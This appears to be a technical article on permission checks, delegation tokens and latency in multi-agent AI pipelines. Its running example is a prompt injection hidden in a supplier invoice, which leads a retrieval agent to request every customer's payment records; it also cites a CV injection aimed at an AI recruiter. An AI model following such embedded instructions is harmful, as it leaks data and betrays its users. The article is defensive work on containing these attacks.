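# Checking permissions at every link of an AI agent pipeline: the delay it adds and the risk of trusting some agents with more

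## What is checked when one agent hands work to another?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching files or calling other software, and carries them out for a user. Engineers often join several agents and tools into an agent pipeline, where each passes work to the next. Each handover is a link, whether from agent to agent, from agent to tool or from tool to data store. At any link, the receiver can run a scope check before acting on a request. This checks whether the request is within the caller's scope, meaning the set of actions and resources the caller may use for the task.

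Checks take time, and a pipeline may have many links. A team can speed up the pipeline by checking at fewer links or by giving an agent permissions so broad that no check will ever refuse it. Either choice increases what an agent can access if it makes a mistake or an outsider hijacks it. The time the checks take and the risk of skipping them differ from link to link, because the information available for the decision also differs.

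### One request, four links

A user asks an assistant to reconcile last month's invoices by matching them against the payments made. The assistant asks a retrieval agent to collect the records, and that agent calls a finance tool, which queries the payments database. *Per-hop PBAC* (Olivier, 2026) uses this example to argue for checking permissions at every link. PBAC, or policy-based access control, uses written rules to allow or deny each request based on its details, not just the caller's fixed role. Olivier writes for Cerbos, which sells software for making these decisions, but the description of the chain is sound whether or not one accepts the sales argument.

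| Link | Who is calling, and for whom | What the caller requests | What a check can use here that was missing earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to assistant | The user, on their own behalf | "Reconcile last month's invoices" | The user's identity and the stated task |
| Assistant to retrieval agent | The assistant, for the user | Gather the invoices and payments | Which agent will do the work, and which part of it |
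| Retrieval agent to finance tool | The retrieval agent, for the user | One particular tool call | The arguments: which organization, which dates, which kind of record |
| Finance tool to payments database | The finance tool, for the user | One database query | The query itself, and so the tables and rows it would touch |

At the start of the chain, nobody can check whether the query covers the right rows, because no query exists yet. Often nobody can list the parties involved either, since agents create many of the links between them while running. Olivier therefore proposes rules that get more specific along the chain. When the assistant calls the retrieval agent, that agent, acting for this user, may read only invoices for the user's organization. At the finance tool, the call and its arguments must belong to the reconciliation task. At the database, the query must stay within the user's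 own records.

Later checks can also lack information that was available earlier. The entrance check has the user's identity and purpose but not the query. The database has the query, but it can't identify the user unless the pipeline passes that identity along. Purpose is even easier to lose. An O'Reilly article, written by someone developing a token format for agent delegation, gives the example of an agent that reads a financial report either to summarize it for the chief financial officer or to send figures to an outside charting service. A rule that considers only the agent and the file can't distinguish between these uses. A good check at the last link therefore needs the exact action, which is already available there, and the user's identity and purpose, which the pipeline has to carry from the first link.

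### Identity, permission and delegation

A check can involve two operations. Authentication verifies who is making a request, and authorization grants that party access to something. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines the terms in much this way, and the usage has held. Even if the retrieval agent proves its identity, that doesn't settle whether it may read suppliers' bank details. But authorization depends on authentication, because a rule about what the finance tool may do for a user is useless if any program can impersonate the finance tool.

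The scope of a permission can be much narrower than access to a whole system. *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, a part of the same 1975 paper, gives the example of an airline whose employees work with the same records but may perform different operations on them. A reservation agent may make or cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline might withhold that second power from reservation agents so that a police request for a list reaches the right level of management.

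Delegation is when the assistant passes on a task along with some authority to carry it out. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. OAuth is the widely used framework for letting one application act on a user's behalf. It uses tokens, pieces of data that a caller presents as proof of permission, and a link can verify a token itself or refer it to a central service. An agent that impersonates the user receives the user's rights, within some limits, and becomes indistinguishable from the user. If the retrieval agent impersonates the user, the finance tool's log will show the user making the call. A delegated token names both the user whose rights are being used and the agent using them.

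The standard also lets a token record earlier actors, nested one inside the next, but a receiver making an access decision must consider only the token's top-level contents and the current actor. A payments database that follows this rule bases its decision on the finance tool and the user it is acting for, and leaves out the retrieval agent even if the token names it. This keeps the decision local and simple, but it also means that if somebody has hijacked the retrieval agent, the next link in the chain is the one best placed to refuse its requests.

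Olivier observes in *Multi-hop delegation for AI agents, and how the consent chain gets lost* (2026) that most naive implementations use impersonation because it is less work.

### Two rules and an old failure

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles underlie most current arguments about agents. Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Least privilege is the rule that each program and user should have only the permissions the job needs.

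Complete mediation determines how often a system checks permission, and least privilege limits what those checks can approve. For the invoices, complete mediation means a check at all four links for every new request. Least privilege means that the retrieval agent can access only one organization's invoices and payments for one month and cannot change a payment. A team needs both rules because four checks against a scope of "everything" will refuse nothing, and a narrow scope has no effect unless some link enforces it.

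*Basic Principles of Information Protection* (1975) warns designers to be skeptical of proposals to improve performance by reusing the result of an earlier check, because somebody may have changed the permissions since. It also presents its principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A violation is a sign of possible trouble, and the designer should review it until the trouble is accounted for or unimportant. By that standard, a team may skip a check for speed if it can explain why skipping it is harmless.

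Checking every access is not enough if the system checks the wrong thing. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates users' code, in a system directory. Engineers gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

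The operating system correctly applied its own rules when it checked whether the compiler could write to the file, but it should have checked whether the compiler could do so for this user. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using for a given request. Making the compiler inspect file names would not have helped much, because someone would have had to update it for every sensitive file, and some users had a legitimate reason to write to that directory. Tymshare added a way for a program to specify which authority it was using, and soon found applications that needed more than two authorities.

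Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not have given it one for the billing file because the user never had one.

The finance tool is in the same position as the compiler. It has its own credential for the payments database and acts for whichever user's request reaches it. If the database verifies only the tool's credential, anyone who can influence the tool's requests can act with the tool's authority.

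An outsider can easily change what an agent is asked to do through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that it follows the outsider's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate for interview. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them. David C calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies. Unlike Tymshare's problem, this one may never be completely fixed, so designers should plan to limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds.

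How often this happens in practice is less clear. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranked prompt injection as the top risk to language-model applications in August 2026, for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few incidents have been recorded. The ranking relies on expert judgment about what could go wrong. The advice that came with it is modest enough to apply even if incidents are rare. In the announcement from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, tells designers to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable controls around what it can access and do.

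### Three ways to arrange the checks

Suppose one of last month's invoices, from a dishonest supplier, contains a hidden instruction for any agent that reads it to collect every customer's payment records. The retrieval agent reads the invoice and follows the instruction.

If permissions are checked only at the entrance, the check correctly approves a request from a user who is allowed to reconcile invoices. No later link checks permissions, so none can refuse the request. The retrieval agent inherits all of the assistant's permissions, the finance tool uses its own broad credential, and the database returns everything that credential covers.

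A scope check at every link can't stop the retrieval agent from obeying the hidden text, but when its next call to the finance tool carries arguments for other customers, the rule there blocks the call. If that rule is too loose, the database can still reject a query that goes beyond the user's records. This works only if the checks are ordinary rules that return the same answer for the same inputs, because a language model acting as the guard could be manipulated in the same way as the agent. A hijacked retrieval agent can still do anything within its scope, including returning false figures for the invoices it was supposed to read, so Olivier's claim that a compromised agent in the middle of such a chain gets exactly one link further is too strong. O'Reilly's article describes a subtler gap, in which each step is acceptable by itself but the sequence carries data somewhere the user never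 approved.

In the remaining arrangement, the assistant obtains one token that covers anything the job might need, and each party passes it on unchanged. Each link may check the token carefully, but the token is genuine and covers the request, so every check succeeds, including the check on the injected request. The checks add delay but provide very little protection. A common variant replaces the user's token with a service's own credentials partway down, so the database, like Tymshare's operating system, checks the service's permissions rather than the user's. The damage one such credential permits depends on all the systems that accept it.

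The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, forbids servers from forwarding the tokens they receive. The specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires a client using authorization over the web to send its token with every request, even within one session. A server must accept only tokens issued for that server and must use a separate token to call another service. *Authorization Security Considerations* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the July 2026 revision, keeps the ban. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes that revision as clarifying established practice and adding no fundamentally new concepts.

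Authorization in the protocol is still optional, however, and Olivier points out that it secures a single link between client and server but does not define how a user's authority should pass across several links. Official guidance is also at an early stage. NIST, the US standards agency, took public comments until April 2026 on its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). For now, the team that builds the invoice pipeline mostly chooses the arrangement itself.

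The number of checks depends on the arrangement. If the retrieval agent fetches fifty invoices one at a time, and each fetch needs one tool call and one query, an entrance-only design makes one check for the whole job. A design that checks every request at every link makes 102: one at each of the first two links, fifty at the finance tool and fifty at the database. Olivier concedes that this would slow every request if each check meant a round trip to a distant service. The proposed remedy is to run the decision program beside the service it protects, where Cerbos says it returns a decision in less than a millisecond. Cerbos sells this kind of product, and the article gives no measurements to support the figure.

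## How fast can a link check scope by itself?

Several research groups have timed checks of the kind Cerbos describes. In these designs, the receiving link decides using the request, written rules or a signed token, without calling a distant server. Most of the measured decisions took well under a millisecond (ms). In one of the experiments, a single call to a language model took more than a second.

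### What the token carries

A capability token is a signed digital pass that lists what its holder may do. The issuer signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the issuer signed exactly this text. The verifier doesn't need to contact the issuer, so the check takes only as long as the arithmetic.

*AIP* (Agent Identity Protocol; Prakash, 2026) describes a token built from blocks. The person or system that starts the job signs the first block, called the root grant. It sets upper limits for every agent later in the chain on which tools they can use, how much they can spend, how long the grant lasts and how many times the task can be delegated. An agent that delegates the task appends a block, signed with its own key, that names the next agent, gives a reason for the delegation and sets that agent's limits. The agent that finishes the work can add a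 final block recording the result and the cost.

An appended block can reduce authority or leave it the same, but never increase it. This narrowing is called attenuation. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), a proposed internet standard that has since expired, sets out the rule for a similar format. The tools and arguments that a new token permits must be a subset of those its parent permits. Each token specifies its holder's public key, and the next token must be signed with the matching private key. The new token also contains a hash of its parent, a short fingerprint computed from the parent's text, so replacing a token in the middle breaks the chain from that point on.

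The holder narrows the scope itself. Under the token-exchange standard, it would have to ask an authorization server for a narrower token at every delegation, which Niyikiza considers impractical for agents that call tools in quick succession or have an unreliable connection.

### One token across two links

In the invoice example, the user's system could sign a root grant and the assistant could narrow it for the retrieval agent like this:

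| Limit | Root grant, signed by the user's system | Block the assistant adds for the retrieval agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read invoices, read payments, send email | Read invoices, read payments |
| Records | The user's organization, any month | The user's organization, last month |
| Budget | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| Lifetime | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Delegations still allowed | Three | Two |

At the first link, the assistant sends this token with the task. At the second link, the retrieval agent attaches it to a call to the finance tool. The finance tool verifies the signature on the root grant, then the signature on the assistant's block. It also checks that no limit in the assistant's block is looser than in the root grant, and that the request falls within the limits. If any check fails, the tool returns an error without querying the database.

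Suppose the retrieval agent has read the dishonest supplier's invoice and now asks for every customer's payments. The request falls outside the permitted records, so the finance tool rejects it. The agent can't edit the assistant's block without invalidating the signature, and adding a new block with access to more records would break the narrowing rule. Prakash tried 100 times to widen a token's scope by adding tools, raising the budget or extending the expiry, and the verifier rejected every attempt.

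That refusal depends on the "Records" row. AIP's simplest set of rules, which Prakash recommends as the default, covers only the tool, budget, number of delegations and expiry. The injected request would pass under those rules, because reading payments is permitted whichever customer they belong to. To block it, a team would need one of AIP's fuller rule sets or a format like Niyikiza's, which limits the arguments of each call. In Niyikiza's format, once a token restricts any argument of a tool, the receiver must reject a call that includes an argument the token doesn't mention or omits one it restricts.

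The budget in AIP is also only a ceiling written on each token, and spending is not subtracted from it. A retrieval agent with a $1.00 budget could therefore give five helpers $1.00 each without breaking the narrowing rule. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that operates the agents.

### How long AIP takes

Prakash wrote the protocol in Python and Rust and timed both on one Apple M3 Max computer. Verifying a token that contained only the root grant took 0.110 ms in Python and 0.188 ms in Rust. With one delegation block, as in the invoice example, it took 0.178 and 0.292 ms, and with five it took 0.447 and 0.745 ms. Each extra block therefore added roughly 0.07 ms in Python and 0.11 ms in Rust. Rust usually runs faster than Python, and Prakash attributes its slower times here to a Rust library that evaluates the token's rules more thoroughly.

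AIP also has a simpler token for a single link, with no chain to verify. Prakash measured its effect on a tool call over HTTP. The call averaged 0.301 ms with no authentication and 0.523 ms with the token. The increase of 0.22 ms is 74% of the original time, but only because the original call was so short. It would add about 0.04% to a call that took half a second.

In the most realistic test, one agent delegated to another, and both used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Creating, extending and verifying the token added 2.35 ms, or 0.086%, to a run that averaged 2,749 ms. The two model calls took 1,020 and 1,727 ms.

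Prakash made only ten of these runs, and they varied in length by about half a second, more than two hundred times the 2.35 ms overhead. The overhead figure is still usable because Prakash timed the token operations separately. But verification averaged 1.455 ms in these runs, about eight times the Python benchmark for one delegation block. Programs often run faster in a tight benchmark loop than when run once between two slow model calls, which may explain some of the gap. A team estimating its own delay should probably start from the higher figure.

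All the software under test ran on one machine with local networking and no heavy load, so the results are little evidence of how long checks would take in a busy pipeline spread over several data centers. Long-lived agents in AIP publish their public keys at a web address. The first time a verifier encounters one of these agents as an issuer, it must also fetch the key, which can take far longer than verifying a signature. Agents created for one task avoid this delay by using the public key itself as their identity.

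### A new token for every call

An AIP token can last for a whole task. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, issue a new one for each tool call the model proposes. The model states a purpose along with the call, and a policy engine, an ordinary program that applies written rules, issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

1. The system has not cut the agent off because of earlier suspicious behavior.
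2. The tool corresponds to a permission in the policy's catalog.
3. No protected argument, such as the recipient of a payment, comes only from untrusted text.
4. The policy allows the stated purpose for this permission.
5. The agent's trust score, which falls after refused or abnormal calls, is high enough.
6. The agent already holds a valid token for any required earlier step, such as reading a balance before sending money.
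7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination of permissions.

The third condition addresses the kind of attack in the invoice example. If the policy protects the customer argument and marks invoice text as untrusted, the engine rejects a request for customers whose names appear only in the supplier's hidden instruction. It would allow the same names if they appeared in the user's task.

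A separate gateway between the agent and the tools checks the token again before forwarding the call. It verifies the signature, the expiry time and whether the agent, action and resource match. It also checks whether the token has been revoked and how many calls it has left. Both can change after the engine signs the token, so the gateway needs up-to-date records as well as a public key. These records let AgentCap enforce a limit on the number of calls, whereas AIP's verifier can't enforce a limit on total spending.

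Tokens can also pass from one agent to another. If the parent token allows action *a* on resource *r*, with call budget *b*, expiry *e* and *d* further delegations, the child token must satisfy

*a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d*.

The action and resource stay the same because each token covers only one of each. Since *d* must fall every time, no chain can continue forever. The gateway verifies the chain from the last token back to the first, checking each signature, each set of limits and any revocation.

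Over 10,000 repetitions, the median time was 66.9 microseconds (0.067 ms) to issue a token and 79.9 microseconds to verify one. A chain with three levels took 151.4 microseconds. A call that needs one new token and one verification therefore spends about 0.15 ms on checks, plus any travel time to the engine and the gateway.

### The cost of a wrong refusal

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while some of the material they read contains injected instructions. AgentDojo has 97 clean tasks and 949 attacked ones.

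| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without and with | Success lost on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0.00% | 75.68%, 75.04% | 7.2 points |

Successful attacks fall sharply for both models, but the test is fairly favorable to the defense. Suresh and Gao wrote the policies after reading the descriptions of the users' tasks, and they leave testing against attackers who adapt to the defense for future work. They did freeze the policies before the evaluation and included no rules aimed at particular injected texts, so they didn't simply fit the policies to the attacks.

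With AgentCap, GPT-4o completed three fewer of the 97 clean tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed seven fewer. Suresh and Gao ran each condition once, and chance alone could explain a difference of three tasks. But a system that refuses any call it can't justify would be expected to lose some tasks. Progent, an earlier system they tested with GPT-4o, shows how much the policy matters. It had about the same attack success rate as AgentCap but completed only 68.04% of clean tasks, compared with 78.35%. The model wrote Progent's policies while running, and they often blocked legitimate calls whose arguments it hadn't anticipated.

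A wrong refusal adds delay even when the task eventually succeeds. AgentCap tells the agent why it was refused so that the agent can look for a permitted alternative, which usually takes another model call. The shorter of Prakash's two model calls averaged 1,020 ms, about 7,000 times as long as issuing and verifying an AgentCap token. At that ratio, one wrong refusal in every 7,000 calls would add as much delay as all the checks combined. The comparison is rough because the numbers come from different systems, but a team that wants a faster pipeline will probably gain more from correcting its rules than from speeding up signature verification. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also recommends that researchers judge least-privilege systems by wrong refusals, the burden on users and latency, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

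### Other measured checks

Rules alone can be even faster than tokens. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a written policy into a program that allows or refuses each tool call, and this program averaged 3 microseconds per decision over 1,801 replayed calls. The same study also tested having a language model judge every call that would change something, which took 347 model calls over 250 simulated tasks. Task success did not differ significantly between the two. NOMOS uses 40 model calls to translate the policy into rules, but only once for each version of the policy, before any user is waiting.

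*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast when a system has to choose permissions as well as check them. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers the agent's plan. Tasks that made several calls across several applications averaged 5.23 seconds with MiniScope and 4.91 seconds without it. When a model chose the permissions, the same kind of task took 20.50 seconds, partly because each prompt had to include the full specification of every application involved. The paper puts MiniScope's overhead at 1–6%, excluding the time users spend approving permissions. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed approval, depending on how cautious the user was. A person reading a permission request would take far longer than any of the programs timed here.

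In *SAGA* (2025), an agent contacts a central service to get permission to talk to another agent, then reuses the resulting token for a fixed number of requests. The receiving agent takes 0.26 ms to check, without contacting the service, that the token belongs to the caller, has not expired and has requests left. With ten requests per token and the parties on three continents, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks lasting between 28 seconds and six minutes. Allowing more requests per token would reduce the delay but let a hijacked agent make more requests before it had to ask for permission again.

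Two other proposals give figures without measurements. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) claims an overhead of less than 1 ms in one place and less than 2 ms in another, and promises full results in a later paper. Its agents also get their tokens from an authorization server, so the local check is only part of the delay. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) estimates that verifying a record of ten delegations takes under 2 ms. This is plausible, since checking eleven signatures at no more than 0.1 ms each would take at most 1.1 ms. But an HDP token only records what the user authorized and leaves enforcement to other software. In HDP's first version, the issuer's key signs every entry, so a valid signature doesn't prove that a particular agent made the delegation.

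| System | What the timing includes | Time | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NOMOS* | One decision by compiled rules | 0.003 ms (mean) | Translating the policy into rules |
| AgentCap (Suresh and Gao) | Issuing one token | 0.067 ms (median) | Travel to the policy engine |
| AgentCap | Verifying one token | 0.080 ms (median) | Travel to the gateway |
| AgentCap | Three-level delegation chain | 0.151 ms (median) | Travel between agents |
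| AIP (Prakash) | Verifying a token with zero to five delegations | 0.110–0.447 ms in Python, 0.188–0.745 ms in Rust | Fetching the issuer's key |
| AIP | Creating and verifying a single-link token during an HTTP call | 0.22 ms added | Any distance between machines |
| AIP | All token operations in a two-agent run | 2.35 ms added | Any distance between machines |
| *SAGA* | Receiver checking a token it issued earlier | 0.26 ms | Getting the token through the central service |
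| MiniScope (Zhu and colleagues) | Choosing permissions and checking calls for a whole task | 1–6% added | Waiting for the user's approval |
| Agentic JWT (Goswami) | Claimed overhead, with no measurements | Under 1 ms or under 2 ms | Cannot be determined |
| HDP (Dalugoda) | Estimate for verifying ten delegations | Under 2 ms | Deciding whether the action is within scope |

The rows describe different jobs on different machines, so comparing them doesn't show which system is faster. Each individual decision measured took less than 1 ms. The longer times come from related work, such as choosing permissions or obtaining a token.

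### What a valid token cannot show

A valid token shows that somebody with authority permitted an action, but not that the user wants it now. If a hijacked retrieval agent reports false totals for the right invoices, every signature will still verify. Prakash explicitly leaves misuse within the granted scope to other defenses. The 600 attacks that AIP rejected in its security test all broke one of the token's rules, for example by forging a signature or reusing an expired token.

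Writing the purpose into the token gives limited protection because the stated purpose may be false. AIP requires every delegation to include a reason, but the verifier checks only that the reason isn't blank. Dalugoda acknowledges that an injected instruction could make a legitimate agent record a misleading description of what it is doing, which HDP can't detect. In AgentCap, the model that states the purpose may itself have been fooled, but the policy limits which purposes it can state, so even a false statement restricts the call.

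AgentCap's rule about where arguments come from gets closer to what the user wanted, but it relies on people labeling the right arguments and fields. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or brought in the attacker's value through a field not marked as untrusted. Others aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't block.

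A series of calls can also have a result that nobody authorized, even if each call is permitted. *ChainCaps* (2026) deals with this by attaching limits to the data as well as to the agent. When a tool combines several pieces of data, the result may go only where all of them were allowed to go, subject to the tool's own rules. For example, if payment records may appear only in the user's report and exchange rates may go anywhere, a spreadsheet combining the two may go only into the report. The agent therefore can't send the spreadsheet to an outside charting service, even if it may use that service for other data. This method works only if operators describe each tool correctly and the data moves through channels that the system can observe.

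Permission can also end while a token is still valid. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release, after which someone revokes the release's only approval. The agent can still carry out the release because the release itself hasn't changed. LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, two toolkits for building agents, run approved calls without checking the approval again. The paper proposes checking that the justification for an action is complete and current when the action takes effect.

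A signature check alone can't detect that the user has withdrawn permission, because the token's text stays the same. AIP limits the problem by recommending token lifetimes of less than an hour, and the example policy in AgentCap uses 30 seconds. HDP's default is 24 hours. If the user cancels the reconciliation after two minutes, the ten-minute token in the invoice example remains usable for another eight minutes unless the finance tool receives notice of the cancellation from whoever recorded it.

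## What does it cost to ask a central service at every link?

The finance tool can check whether someone has withdrawn a permission by querying a central service where administrators record such changes, but it has to wait for the answer. In recent measurements, such services took from a few milliseconds to more than a second to respond, depending mostly on distance, load and how many records they read or wrote per request.

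### Exchanging a token or asking for a decision

Suppose the retrieval agent has called the finance tool, which must now query the payments database. Under the token-exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, the tool first gets a token for that database:

1. The finance tool sends the token it received to an authorization server, along with the name of the database and the scope it wants. It also proves its own identity.
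2. The server validates the token and applies its policy for that database.
3. If the policy allows the request, the server returns a new token. Otherwise it returns an error.
4. The finance tool attaches the new token to its query, and the database verifies it.

Without the proof of identity in the first step, anyone who stole one token could trade it for others. The new token in the standard's example lasts one minute.

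The new token is usually meant to be narrower than the old one, but the standard leaves that to the server's policy. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that a client may request and receive more scope than an earlier party in the chain had. To prevent this, the server has to compare the requested scope with the old token's scope and grant only the overlap.

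The finance tool can instead pause a particular call and ask a policy decision service whether to allow it. The tool sends a description of the call: the user, the agent acting for the user, the action and the records involved. The service looks up any facts its rules need, such as the user's organization, and replies "allow" or "deny". The OpenID Foundation published a standard format for these requests in January 2026, according to Cerbos' *Envoy ext_authz*.

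A token from an exchange can cover many calls until it expires. A policy decision can take a call's exact arguments into account, but each call needs its own decision.

### Where the time goes

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip between London and New York takes at least 56 ms, however fast the service is. Opening a new encrypted connection usually takes two more round trips, one to connect and one to agree on encryption keys. Travel would therefore add at least 167 ms to the first check and at least 56 ms to each later check over the same connection.

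Authrim's *Token Exchange Load Test* shows how the rest of the time is divided. In December 2025, Authrim sent requests from Portland, Oregon, to its own authorization server on Cloudflare's network. As the load rose to 2,500 requests per second, the median exchange took 76 ms. The server program took about 23 ms of that, mostly waiting for signing keys and revocation records. It used the processor for only 2.2 ms. The remaining 50 ms or so was network travel and other overhead outside the program. This breakdown is rough because it subtracts medians, but computation was clearly a small part of the wait.

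*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a policy service in which looking up an agent's permissions also takes longer than applying the rules. Uchibeke founded the company that runs the service. The median decision took 53 ms: about 20 ms to find the agent's permissions, 15 ms to apply the rules, 10 ms to sign the decision and 8 ms to handle the web request. These figures exclude travel between the agent and the service, so an agent with a 30 ms round trip would wait about 83 ms.

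Styra's *5 OPA Deployment Performance Models for Microservices* emphasizes network delay even more. Styra created Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used program for applying written rules, and says that reaching OPA almost always takes longer than applying the rules.

There are exceptions. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), which timed a control system on simulated requests, OPA took 6.8 ms of a 12.4 ms check. Large rule sets can also be slow. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) tested an engine that reads its policies in order, with the matching policy always last. The median decision took 0.06 ms with 10 policies and 17 ms with 5,000. Uchibeke's service first selects the rules for the requested kind of action, which typically leaves three to eight to evaluate.

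Queueing can become the largest source of delay once a service nears its limit. When Authrim raised the target load from 2,500 to 3,000 requests per second, the median exchange time rose from 76 ms to 1,657 ms, while processor time stayed at about 2 ms. Requests were waiting for the store that holds keys and revocations.

*/v1/authorize performance baseline (TASK-1313)* reports a similar collapse in another authorization gateway. The median check took 3 ms at 150 requests per second but five seconds at 1,000, where more than half the requests failed. The gateway's developers attribute the slowdown to the database records it writes for every decision. Applying the rules took only 0.13 ms, so a faster rule engine would have made almost no difference.

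### Nearby and distant services

A central service also responds more slowly when its parts are farther apart. Ruivo (2025), in *Keycloak Performance Benchmarks*, tested Keycloak, an identity server, across three data centers in one region. Ninety-nine percent of logins and token refreshes finished within 47 ms. Adding 10 ms to each network round trip raised that time to 84 ms, and adding 20 ms raised it to 130 ms. The increase was about four times the added delay, which suggests that a slow request made about four internal round trips one after another. Ruivo advises against spreading Keycloak across regions.

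When vendors claim very fast decisions, they usually assume that the service runs beside the application. Olivier's figure for Cerbos and Aserto's typical range of 0.5 to 2 ms both rest on this assumption. Two measurements make such figures believable. AI Agent Assembly's *PolicyService CheckAction RPC* reports about 0.08 ms for a request and its reply between programs on one machine. *SafeNom* (2026) tested policy checks in proxies, small programs that sit beside each service and handle its traffic. The checks added less than 4 ms in total to requests that led to as many as 40 calls between services.

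A local service can still be slow, though. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) timed Oathpost, a control system Shaw built for agents, running entirely on one laptop. The median decision took 39.5 ms when the agent's own code requested it and 91.8 ms through an MCP gateway. Oathpost applies every policy with two separate engines and writes an audit record to a database before it answers. Uchibeke's local version took 174 ms, more than three times as long as the cloud service, because running a separate Python process added overhead.

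Some rules, such as those that decide who may open a shared document, need a very large store of permissions. Several current products are modeled on Google's Zanzibar, which the company described in 2019. *Google Zanzibar Deep Dive*, by kt, reports that Zanzibar held over two trillion permission entries and answered ten million checks per second, 95% of them within 10 ms. OpenFGA's *Read AI Case Study* describes a recent system of this kind at a company that makes an AI notetaker for meetings. It holds 5.3 billion records and averages 1.8 ms per request.

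These stores can also slow down. AuthZed, which makes a similar product, describes in *Zed File #Z-4902* a customer whose slowest 5% of checks took a second or more as traffic grew. ZITADEL, which makes an identity server, found a comparable gap between typical and slow requests in an August 2026 test of token introspection. In token introspection, a link checks with the issuer whether a token is still valid.

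| Service | Request | Typical time | Slower requests | Travel from the caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authrim | Token exchange | 76 ms (median) | 5% took 225 ms or more | Included |
| Keycloak (Ruivo) | Login or token refresh | Not given | 1% took 47 ms or more | Included, within one region |
| ZITADEL | Token introspection | 33 ms (median) | 5% took 1.1 s or more | Left out |
| Uchibeke's cloud service | Policy decision | 53 ms (median) | 5% took about 63 ms or more | Left out |
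| OpenFGA at Read AI | Permission lookup | 1.8 ms (average) | 1% took 20 ms or more | Not stated |
| Oathpost (Shaw) | Policy decision | 39.5–91.8 ms (medians) | 10% took 52.5–113.8 ms or more | None, one laptop |
| AI Agent Assembly | Policy decision | 0.08 ms (mean) | Not given | None, one machine |

Most of the figures come from the companies or developers behind these products. The tests also used different loads and hardware, so the table can't show which product is fastest. For a team choosing where to put its checks, the last column matters most. Uchibeke's 53 ms isn't directly comparable to Authrim's 76 ms, because only Authrim's figure includes the trip to the server.

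### Ways to avoid the trip

A team can run the policy service beside each tool. The service then needs its own copy of the rules, which can be out of date. SecureAuth, for example, has its local services fetch the rules from a central server at intervals. If the interval is one minute, a local service may apply a withdrawn rule for up to a minute. If a rule depends on facts in a distant database, the service still has to query that database.

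The finance tool can also reuse a token by making one exchange and attaching the new token to all fifty invoice queries. The new token may then keep working after a permission is withdrawn, even if someone revokes the original, because token exchange creates no lasting connection between the two. Jones and colleagues let implementers choose whether revoking the original also revokes the new token.

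Fetching a token in advance hides the delay without removing it. While the language model is still generating its next step, other software can request the token that step will probably need. But nobody knows the call's arguments yet, so the token has to cover every call the model might plausibly make. Part of the token's lifetime also passes before the first call.

When an agent already knows several of its next calls, it can check permissions for them together. AWS lets an application request up to 30 decisions at once, so an agent with a list of fifty invoices would need two requests instead of fifty. But the decisions for the last invoices may be several minutes old by the time the agent reaches those invoices.

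Finally, a link can cache decisions, storing each answer and reusing it when the same question comes up. Some claims of very fast checks depend on caching. For example, sysdesign-wiki's *How Convera built fine-grained API authorization with Amazon Verified Permissions* (2026) describes a payments company whose sub-millisecond decisions are cached at the entrance to its systems.

The link needs a precise rule for which requests can share a stored answer. Suppose the finance tool stores "the retrieval agent may read payments" without recording whose payments. When the agent reads the dishonest supplier's invoice and asks for other customers' records, the stored answer lets the request through. Storing a separate answer for every invoice prevents this, but a job that reads fifty different invoices once each will never reuse an answer. For this job, the tool could cache one decision for the user's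 organization and month, then check each call's arguments against those limits itself.

### How long a withdrawn permission still works

Suppose the finance tool caches an approval for five minutes, and an administrator withdraws the permission one second later. The tool will keep accepting calls for another 299 seconds, which is about 600 calls at two calls per second. If the withdrawal comes at a random moment during the five minutes, the average is about 300 calls.

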